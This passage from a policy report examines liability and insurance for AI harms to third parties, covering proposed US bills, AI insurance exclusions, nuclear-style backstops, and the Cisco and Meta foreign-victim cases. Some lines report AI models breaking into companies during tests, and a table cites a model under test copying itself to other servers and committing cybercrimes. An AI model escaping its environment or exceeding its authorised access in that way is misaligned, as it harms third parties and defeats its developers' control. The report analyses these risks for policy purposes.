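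Strict liability for ordinary injuries has less of this effect. The victim doesn't have to prove what the developer knew, and a developer that pays for every injury has a reason to learn how to prevent injuries. Still, internal research can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. The legislature could require developers to test their models and keep the results, but it is hard to write a rule that makes a company look for dangers nobody has thought of. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that government bodies or neutral experts must check that developers investigate their risks properly.

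He would keep negligence as the main basis for lawsuits, but change it in two ways that could help third parties:

- Developers would have a duty to take care that their models don't act in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Victims could then claim for financial or emotional harm that negligence law usually excludes.
- If a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without further evidence. One of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles what the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges against OpenAI.

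With these changes, the teacher in the phishing example could get her case to a jury without identifying a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care, a defense that would not be enough under the Rhode Island bills. The changes would also help companies that a model broke into during a test.

### Other American proposals

Several other bills would change who can sue a developer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the options for dealing with harm by AI agents into liability, immunity and funds that pay victims without proof of fault.

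The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue developers based on product liability. Third parties could probably use it, since product liability ordinarily covers bystanders. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so a third party could sue under the state's existing product liability law.

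The model bill could help people whom the Rhode Island bills leave out, because a user's bad intentions would not automatically defeat their claims. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other things, how well its safeguards resisted foreseeable misuse. The developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly liable if each had contributed closely enough to the harm, so a victim could collect full damages from whichever of them could pay. The developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to a deployer, or use terms of service to choose the court. It would have to keep test results and other safety records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if any were missing.

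Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would give them immunity for errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about their models and not act recklessly. A patient who never dealt with the developer could still sue the doctor, but would have no claim against a developer that qualified, even if the doctor had used the AI carefully.

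Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

| Proposal | Can a third party sue the developer? | Main limit |
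|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 | Yes | No strict liability if the user intended or could have anticipated the model's conduct |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Yes | No claim of any kind if the model met the human standard of care |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably | The claim must fit product liability |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Yes | The victim must show that the model was defective |
| RISE Act | Not for errors in a professional's work, if the developer qualifies | The victim can still sue the professional |
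| Illinois SB 3444 | Not for the largest disasters, if the developer qualifies | Smaller accidents stay under ordinary law |

The Illinois bill would remove liability for the disasters that worry Weil most. A company worth hundreds of billions could easily pay for a disaster that cost $2 billion, but under the bill, the people hurt in it would get nothing from a developer that had published its reports and been merely careless. The bill might make less practical difference in the worst disasters, since a developer could not pay for those anyway.

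## Insurance and the nuclear liability precedent

A court can order a developer to pay for a disaster, but the victims can collect only from what the developer owns and any insurance it has. Under a liability policy, an insurer pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder, up to a limit, and usually pays the policyholder's lawyers too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers supply 90% of the money that tort victims receive.

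### Who can claim from the insurer

Suppose a court orders the supermarket in the earlier example to pay $500,000 to the pedestrian whose hip its robot broke. The supermarket's insurer will normally pay her. But the policy is a contract between the insurer and the supermarket, and in most US states she must establish the supermarket's liability before she can claim against the insurer. If the supermarket then fails to pay, California lets her sue the insurer for the amount of the judgment, up to the policy's limit. France lets victims sue a liability insurer from the start, and Britain lets them do so once the policyholder is insolvent.

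An insurer that could refuse to pay the supermarket can usually refuse to pay the pedestrian too. It might argue that the supermarket reported the accident too late, lied on its application, or bought a policy that excludes this kind of harm. Laws that make insurance compulsory often remove some of these defences. Many countries require a motor insurer to pay an injured pedestrian even if the driver broke the policy's conditions, and leave the insurer to recover the money from the driver.

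If the supermarket's insurance policy excludes AI, the supermarket still owes the pedestrian $500,000, which a national chain could pay itself. A start-up with the same exclusion and $50,000 in the bank would go bankrupt, and the pedestrian would get at most a tenth of her loss.

Insurers also don't cover harm that the policyholder intended, so a gunman's insurance will not compensate the people he shot. OpenAI's insurance could still cover a claim that the company carelessly failed to prevent a shooting. California and Florida generally forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so victims can collect those damages only from the company.

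### Policies that exclude AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expect these policies to cover most of the AI claims seen so far, partly because courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. An explicit AI exclusion removes that ambiguity.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI to their policies. Many of them already use Verisk's policy forms. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy. A narrower one removes cover only for harms of that last kind, and another applies to policies for finished products and completed work. Verisk defines generative AI as models that can create content or responses. If the delivery robot used a language model to plan its route, the supermarket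 and its insurer could argue over whether the exclusion applied.

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, and more than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion, so these figures are a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal when policies are next renewed.

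Insurers have reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They can't easily see which models a customer uses, what for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. They also normally expect only a few customers to have accidents in a given year, but many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect nearly all of an insurer's customers and produce thousands of claims at once.

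CSIS worries mainly that businesses without insurance will adopt AI more slowly. Slower adoption would have some benefit for pedestrians, since a business may never put a robot on the street if nobody will insure it. A pedestrian is worse off if the business runs its robots uninsured and cannot compensate her for an injury.

Some insurers sell explicit cover for AI. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. CSIS reports that a customer can get at most $25 million to $50 million in cover from this specialist market.

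### How much cover the developers have

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the real amount was much lower. Even $300 million is not much more than the $243 million that the Miami jury awarded against Tesla over a single crash.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. The company admitted that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also told investors that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*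 (2026).

Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the mention is not evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks those risks are. The statement about insurance is more informative because Anthropic knows what its policies cover.

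Anthropic has already had one loss that its insurance did not fully cover, the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated books, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. In a disaster, customers claiming under those indemnities could compete with third parties for the same money, although some of what the customers received might go to third parties who had sued them.

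Large disasters are especially likely to fall outside existing policies. Trout expects nearly all policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers one data breach and its customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer treats the lawsuits as one claim and pays at most $5 million in total.

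### A precaution that a developer would not buy

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution saves society

(0.01 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $500 million a year,

so it is worth buying. A developer with only $20 billion can lose no more than $20 billion, however large the accident. For that developer the precaution saves

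0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million a year,

which is less than it costs. In the formula from the first section, *s* is at most 20% even if every victim sues and wins.

Insurance can raise the saving from the precaution if the premium reflects the risk. With $20 billion of such cover, the precaution lowers the fair premium by another $100 million. This brings the total saving to $200 million, which is still too little.

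| The developer's position | Money available to victims | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn of its own, no insurance | $20bn | $100m | No |
| The same, with $20bn of risk-priced cover | $40bn | $200m | No |
| The same, with $20bn of cover at a flat price | $40bn | $100m | No |
| The same, with $40bn of risk-priced cover | $60bn | $300m | It breaks even |
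| Enough money to pay for everything | $100bn | $500m | Yes |

Trout estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, so this developer could not get the $40 billion it would need to break even.

Insurance at a flat price compensates victims but gives the developer no extra reason to be careful. For smaller accidents, it can weaken the incentive the developer already has. If the accident would cost $15 billion instead of $100 billion, halving the risk saves an uninsured developer $75 million a year, but saves nothing for a developer with full cover at a flat price. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, adjusting premiums, refusing bad risks, and making customers pay the first part of any loss.

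A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy this much insurance unless the law requires it. In the example, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million a year, and much of the benefit would go to victims the company could not otherwise have paid. There is some evidence that requiring cover reduces harm. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas, which found that environmental damage fell after the state required producers to have financial cover.

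### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

In his 2025 article, Trout considers which AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Using mid-2025 figures, he thought many of the start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

Anthropic's finances have since changed a great deal. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

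With $131 billion, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion accident in full, so the precaution would be worth buying for the company. It would still be judgment-proof for a $1 trillion accident. Halving a 1% annual chance of that accident would save society an expected $5 billion a year but save Anthropic only about $655 million, because the company can't lose more than its $131 billion.

A developer may also lack the money to compensate victims when they need it. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If an accident destroyed its business, suppliers might claim against the same assets as victims, and American bankruptcy law generally gives injured people no priority over other unsecured creditors. Smaller developers have fewer assets to begin with.

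Trout argued in 2024 that judgment-proof developers were a main reason for compulsory insurance. By 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that such developers were not the industry's largest problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This is only a thought experiment, but it fits Anthropic's case. A company that can pay for most accidents may still neglect rare ones because it is racing its competitors or underestimates the danger.

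### Accidents to customers and accidents to others

Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. His examples for AI are roughly these:

| | Harm to a customer | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
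| Rare and very large | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

The break-ins of 2026 were much smaller versions of the last example.

Insurers have less to add when customers are hurt, because competition already encourages some safety work. A developer whose model invents facts loses sales, and the first to solve the problem would gain a large advantage. Liability is the main financial pressure on developers to protect third parties, and Trout gives several reasons why it may be too weak for rare disasters without an insurer.

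Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results, so a developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers every large developer gains when any of them has fewer accidents. American car insurers have funded crash tests and safety research for decades for a similar reason. An insurer also has no stake in which developer gets ahead, so it loses nothing by insisting on a test that delays a release.

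Overconfidence is another problem, because the developer most willing to build a powerful system quickly is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. A premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill. Insurers also have practice with rare disasters, since European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Trout would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude, and leave routine accidents to the existing market. He hopes this would lead to a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover only itself, because the risk would stay with the company.

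Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from new demand for it. He discloses this in the article and says the company did not fund the research.

The mandate's effect would also depend on liability law, because an insurer has reason to prevent only the harm its customer would have to pay for. If a model breaks into a retailer's network and the law bars recovery of the lost sales as pure economic loss, the developer's insurer pays nothing for them. Compulsory insurance can help a victim when the developer couldn't otherwise pay, but only if the law recognises the victim's harm.

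### The lesson from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, are much less optimistic. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers may reduce their customers' liability without making anyone safer.

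Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods had earlier interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about what happens after a company is hacked. The insurer often arranges for a law firm to run the investigation, so that the company can keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits. Lawyers may tell the investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. This makes victims less likely to win, but the company also learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

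Third parties harmed by AI already struggle to trace the harm to a developer's decisions. An insurer that paid experts to keep the evidence from them would leave them worse off than if no insurer were involved.

CSIS draws a more favourable lesson from the same history, arguing that insurers' requirements shaped corporate security while Congress passed only narrow laws. But it also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check customers' claims about their defences.

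Trout accepts that legal manoeuvring is the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. He proposes making liability clearer and stricter. If a developer must pay regardless of fault, it has less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness, though it would still benefit from hiding evidence that its model caused the harm.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI disasters resemble hacks or nuclear accidents. Cyber insurers have huge numbers of customers and face attackers who change their methods, while nuclear insurers have a few large customers and send engineers to inspect them. Frontier AI has few developers, which favours Trout's comparison with nuclear power, but the technology changes much faster than reactors do. Trout's own review of past disasters concludes that insurers can price known dangers but struggle with those nobody has thought of.

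### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but insurers would not cover the largest accidents they could imagine. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, utilities had to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available, the government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody was liable for anything above the total. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

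For a large reactor, the money now comes from these layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge, if claims and legal costs require it | The same owners | About $750 million |
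| Anything more | Nobody is liable, but Congress has promised to consider further compensation | Not fixed |

With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is

$500m + (95 × $158m × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion.

An owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years, although the government can advance money. Less money is available to European victims under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the treaty's layers of compensation as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in all.

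The Act also channels the cost to the plant's operator. If a faulty valve caused an accident, victims could still sue the valve's maker, but the operator's insurance and the industry's payments would cover the maker's liability. Victims therefore don't lose money by suing the wrong company. The Paris Convention instead makes the operator the only company victims can sue.

In a sufficiently serious accident, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies must give up the right to argue that they were careful, that the victim was partly to blame, or, within limits, that the victim sued too late. Victims still have to prove that radiation from the accident caused their injuries.

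### What Three Mile Island paid

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave, and many others left too. Insurance adjusters quickly began giving families money for living expenses and asked them only to return what they did not spend. Some families sent back several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families.

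Residents and businesses then sued for their economic losses, and the insurers settled. About 2,000 people brought separate claims for cancer and other illnesses, but a federal judge rejected them in 1996 because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that they had received harmful doses of radiation. By the time the last case ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This was roughly half of the $140 million in the first layer, and no accident has required money from the second layer.

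The early payments are a good model for compensating third parties, who got money within days without having to prove fault. The waiver of defences did not help the people who sued over illnesses, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

The accident is weaker evidence that liability makes operators careful, because the owner also had its own losses to avoid. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, far more than the payments to other people, and the owner lost a new power station. An AI developer may lose nothing comparable when its model harms strangers.

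An operator today would also pay only a small part of the damages from its own accident. If an operator with one reactor caused a $16 billion disaster, it would owe about $166 million after the first layer, or 1% of the total, and its competitors would owe nearly all the rest. That gives each operator a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which the institute's warnings to a utility were ignored, so it sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of two senior executives.

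### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The public bears any loss above the cap, as victims or as taxpayers. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion. The companies would pay $16.3 billion and avoid the other $83.7 billion. If the yearly chance of such an accident at one reactor is 1 in 100,000, the cap saves the industry an expected $837,000 per reactor each year, or $8.4 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

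Economists' estimates of the cap's value vary for the same reason. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the benefit was less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. So the cap is probably a subsidy, though not a large one if severe accidents are as rare as the industry believes.

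Trout defends caps by comparing them with what victims would get otherwise. If a reactor owner had $2 billion and no insurance, unlimited liability would give victims at most $2 billion, while the Act gives them up to $16.3 billion. The US Supreme Court used a similar argument when it upheld the original cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

Unlimited liability does not ensure that an operator can pay for the harm it causes. Japanese law set no cap on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster, but the operator had far too little money, and the government had to finance the compensation.

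The nuclear precedent shows that compulsory insurance and shared payments benefit victims, but it does not show that a liability cap does. Germany required each nuclear operator to have €2.5 billion of financial cover and left the operator's liability unlimited. Insurers could price the cover because their exposure was limited, and victims could still claim against the operator's own assets if the insurance ran out.

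Trout also argues that very high limits stop improving safety. In his 2024 paper, he suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, without making them more careful. Even if he is right, a higher cap would compensate more victims, and a developer that withdrew an activity because it could not afford the risk might be making the right choice.

### A similar backstop for AI

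Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the Act to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, and nobody else, including the deployer, would be liable. The Act, by contrast, channels the cost to the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Trout argues that AI developers are usually best placed to prevent these accidents, especially as models act more independently. But a victim could no longer seek compensation from a deployer with more money than the developer.

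CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, in the style of the Price-Anderson Act, for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It would introduce the scheme in stages. It also proposes three other measures:

- a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers can estimate how often losses happen and how large they are;
- a working group of federal and state officials on AI exclusions, before insurers settle on another round of standard wording;
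- licensed organisations that would check a company's safeguards against agreed standards.

CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its proposals and believes the others depend on it. The checks could do more for third parties, because an insurer that can verify a precaution can lower the premium for it. In the example above, that raises the saving from $100 million to $200 million.

A government backstop creates its own moral hazard. Trout criticises both the Price-Anderson Act and the federal terrorism insurance programme for charging essentially the same rate whatever the risk. He also cites evidence that the terrorism programme has made insurers less careful than those in comparable countries. But both programmes led private companies to provide more cover than they would have offered alone.

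An AI scheme would also have far fewer companies to share the cost. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but six AI developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each. Anthropic could afford that today, but a smaller developer might not be able to, and a disaster bad enough to trigger the payments might also deter the investors whose money it would need to make them.

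Nuclear power may be a poor guide to when the scheme should pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. A radiation leak happens in a particular place, and instruments can measure the radiation. Officials would find it harder to decide whether a wave of cyberattacks counted as one AI accident or hundreds of separate crimes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over which AI incidents should qualify. Victims of an excluded incident would have to sue under ordinary law, as the people who blamed Three Mile Island for their illnesses did.

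## Foreign victims in the Cisco and Meta cases

A developer's insurance helps victims in other countries only if a court orders the developer to pay them. These victims can sue in the developer's home country, where it probably keeps most of its money, or nearer to where the harm happened. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued the networking company Cisco in its home state of California. Two Ethiopians sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in Kenya.

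A foreign victim of an American AI developer would face many of the same obstacles as the foreign victims in the Cisco and Meta cases, because these obstacles depend mostly on where the company, the victim and the court are. Neither case involves a frontier model. Cisco allegedly built a surveillance system for the Chinese government, and Meta used a ranking algorithm to decide which posts people saw.

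### The Alien Tort Statute

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute in 1789, after attacks on foreign diplomats embarrassed the new country. It lets federal courts hear a foreigner's tort claim if the tort was "committed in violation of the law of nations" (international law) or of a US treaty. Lawyers hardly used it until 1980, when a federal appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan police official for torture.

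The Alien Tort Statute gives courts the power to hear these claims but does not create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that judges could create one if the plaintiff relied on a clear rule of international law that civilised nations accept and the court decided that allowing the claim was prudent.

Three later rulings left little room for such claims:

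- *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013). Nigerians accused Shell of helping Nigeria's government to kill and torture protesters. The Court held that the statute does not cover violations that happen outside the United States.
- *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018). Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of handling money for the attackers, partly through its New York branch. The Court held that foreign corporations cannot be defendants.
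- *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021). Six people from Mali said that traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States did not connect the case to the country closely enough.

The best remaining defendant was an American company that had done much of the alleged wrong on American soil.

### What Cisco allegedly built

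China's Communist Party banned Falun Gong in 1999 and wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track the group's members online. The plaintiffs suing Cisco say Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so Cisco's engineers designed it in the United States. The system allegedly identified individual Falun Gong members from patterns in their internet use. Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. The plaintiffs say officials used the system to find them or their relatives, and used information it collected to pressure them during torture.

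Cisco has long denied tailoring its products for repression. No court has tested the allegations, because the case never reached a trial.

The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture and six other violations. Under the standard that the federal appeals court for California applied in 2023, aiding and abetting required that somebody committed the violation, that the defendant's help had a substantial effect on it, and that the defendant knew it was helping. Some other courts also required the defendant to want the violation to happen.

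A company that sold ordinary routers to the Chinese police would probably not meet this test. The plaintiffs had a stronger claim because they alleged that Cisco's marketing in China promoted the system as useful for *douzheng*, the Communist Party's term for its violent campaigns against Falun Gong. The appeals court let the case continue.

### The 2026 ruling

On June 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Cisco had argued only that the statute does not cover aiding and abetting. Justice Barrett went further and held that judges may no longer create any new right to sue under it. She left in place the right to sue for the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors, and breaking a promise of safe passage.

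Barrett's two main reasons were that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress and that these cases nearly always require an American court to judge the conduct of foreign governments or individuals, which may damage foreign relations.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China was not a defendant and had not objected to this case, although it had objected to an earlier one. Her answer on foreign relations is persuasive for this case, but it is weaker against Barrett's argument about Congress, which had created a right to sue over torture in 1991 and had not extended it to other abuses.

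One plaintiff, a US citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, but that claim failed too. The Act allows claims against someone who "subjects" another person to torture, and eight of the nine justices agreed that this does not include people who merely help the torturer. The Act also covers only individual defendants, so nobody can use it to sue a company.

The plaintiffs sued in 2011. In its formal judgment in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al.* (2026), the US Supreme Court ordered them to pay $3,685.64 in costs.

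The decision also removes companies' reason to settle, because such claims can no longer succeed. Few people had won a final judgment under the statute, but Barrett acknowledged that many more had obtained large settlements, some worth millions of dollars. David Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, writes in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the Court "nullified any effective examination under federal law" of such claims.

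Foreigners can still bring ordinary tort claims, such as wrongful death or assault, in American courts. Eleven villagers from Aceh in Indonesia accused ExxonMobil of responsibility for abuses by soldiers guarding its gas field. They settled in 2023, 22 years after suing and shortly before their tort claims were due to go to trial. Such plaintiffs also face time limits, disputes over which country's law applies, and *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine OpenAI has used to argue that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in Canada.

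### A killing in Ethiopia and a court in Kenya

Meareg Amare, an ethnic Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between Ethiopia's government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook users posted his photograph and address and accused him of supporting the rebels. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that commenters called him a "snake", and that some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts would only warn him.

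The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, reported two posts. Facebook's moderators removed neither before the murder, according to Global Witness' *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*. On November 3, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

Abrham's family fled to the United States. In December 2022 he sued Meta in Nairobi together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher who lives in Kenya, had received death threats on Facebook. They allege that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts because hateful content keeps people on the site.

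The claimants in the Meta case want an apology, more moderators who know the relevant languages, and changes to the algorithm, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the case. They also want two funds, one for victims of ordinary posts and one for victims of paid posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) puts the total at £1.8 billion.

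The plaintiffs chose Kenya because a contractor's staff in Nairobi moderated Facebook posts from much of Africa, including Ethiopia. Kenya also has no equivalent of Section 230, which would be a serious obstacle to their case in the United States. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in a South Carolina church argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claim.

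Meta asked the Kenyan court to throw the case out. It argued that it was a Delaware company with no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, that the contractor had stopped moderating for it in March 2023, and that Kenya's constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia. It added that both men had opened Facebook accounts and accepted terms that send disputes to courts in California. The plaintiffs answered that they were suing over violations of constitutional rights, including the right to life, not over a contract.

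On April 3, 2025, the High Court of Kenya refused to dismiss *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The ruling is limited. The judge explained that a court should end a case at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and that the two sides disagreed about the facts of Meta's presence in Kenya. But the judge held that the court can consider whether decisions by moderators in Kenya violated people's rights in other countries. The judge also asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case, because it raises unsettled questions about AI and human rights.

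Meta appealed. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes two related suits in which content moderators accused Meta and its contractors of mistreating them. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal let both suits continue. The ruling is encouraging for Abrham and Tekle, although the moderators had worked in Nairobi and so had a closer connection with Kenya.

Foxglove expected a decision within months of a hearing in Nairobi in July 2026, and the case was due back in the High Court on November 12. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. Nearly four years after the suit began, the courts had considered only whether it could go ahead. At a trial, Abrham would still have to show that the posts led the gunmen to his father and that Facebook's ranking or moderation made a difference.

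### Collecting a Kenyan judgment

Suppose the Kenyan court orders Meta to pay Abrham $5 million. If Meta refuses, he can ask the court to seize its assets in Kenya, such as money that local advertisers owe it, but he may not find much. Nothias reports that the plaintiffs could not find an address for Meta in Kenya, so the court allowed them to deliver the legal papers in California.

Abrham would then have to take the judgment to California, where Meta has its headquarters. The United States has no treaty with Kenya on enforcing judgments, so state law governs. California ordinarily enforces a foreign court's final award of money without trying the case again, but Meta could raise several objections:

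- Kenya had no power over Meta. The California judge would examine this again by American standards, and Meta would repeat that the office in Nairobi belonged to a contractor.
- The plaintiffs had agreed to sue in California. The judge may refuse enforcement on this ground but need not. A relative who had never opened a Facebook account would have a good answer to it.
- The Kenyan proceedings were unfair, or Kenya's courts are not impartial. Meta would need evidence of this.
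- The judgment conflicts with American protection of speech. A 2010 federal law blocks foreign defamation judgments that the First Amendment or Section 230 would have prevented. Abrham could reply that he is suing over a death and not over his father's reputation.

California's statute also covers only money awards and excludes penalties. An order to change Facebook's algorithm would therefore depend on the judge's willingness to respect the Kenyan court. Meta could argue that an order to put £1.8 billion into funds for unnamed victims is a penalty.

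American courts have refused to enforce large foreign judgments. In 2005 a Nicaraguan court awarded about $97 million to 150 banana workers who said that a pesticide had made them sterile. A federal judge in Miami refused to enforce the award against Dole and Dow in 2009, partly because Nicaragua had passed a special law that made it very hard for the companies to defend themselves. American courts had earlier declined to hear many similar claims, saying they belonged abroad.

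The need to win twice reduces what a company expects to pay. If Abrham had a 40% chance of winning in Kenya and a 50% chance of enforcing the award in California, Meta's expected share of the loss would be

0.4 × 0.5 = 20%,

even if the award covered his loss in full. That share is *s* in the earlier formula.

### What the victims of Bhopal received

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 5,000 people, by the government's later count, and injured hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the factory.

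Victims of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak filed about 145 suits in the United States. India's government gave itself the sole right to represent the victims and argued that its own courts could not handle such a large case. In 1986 Judge John Keenan in New York disagreed and sent the litigation to India.

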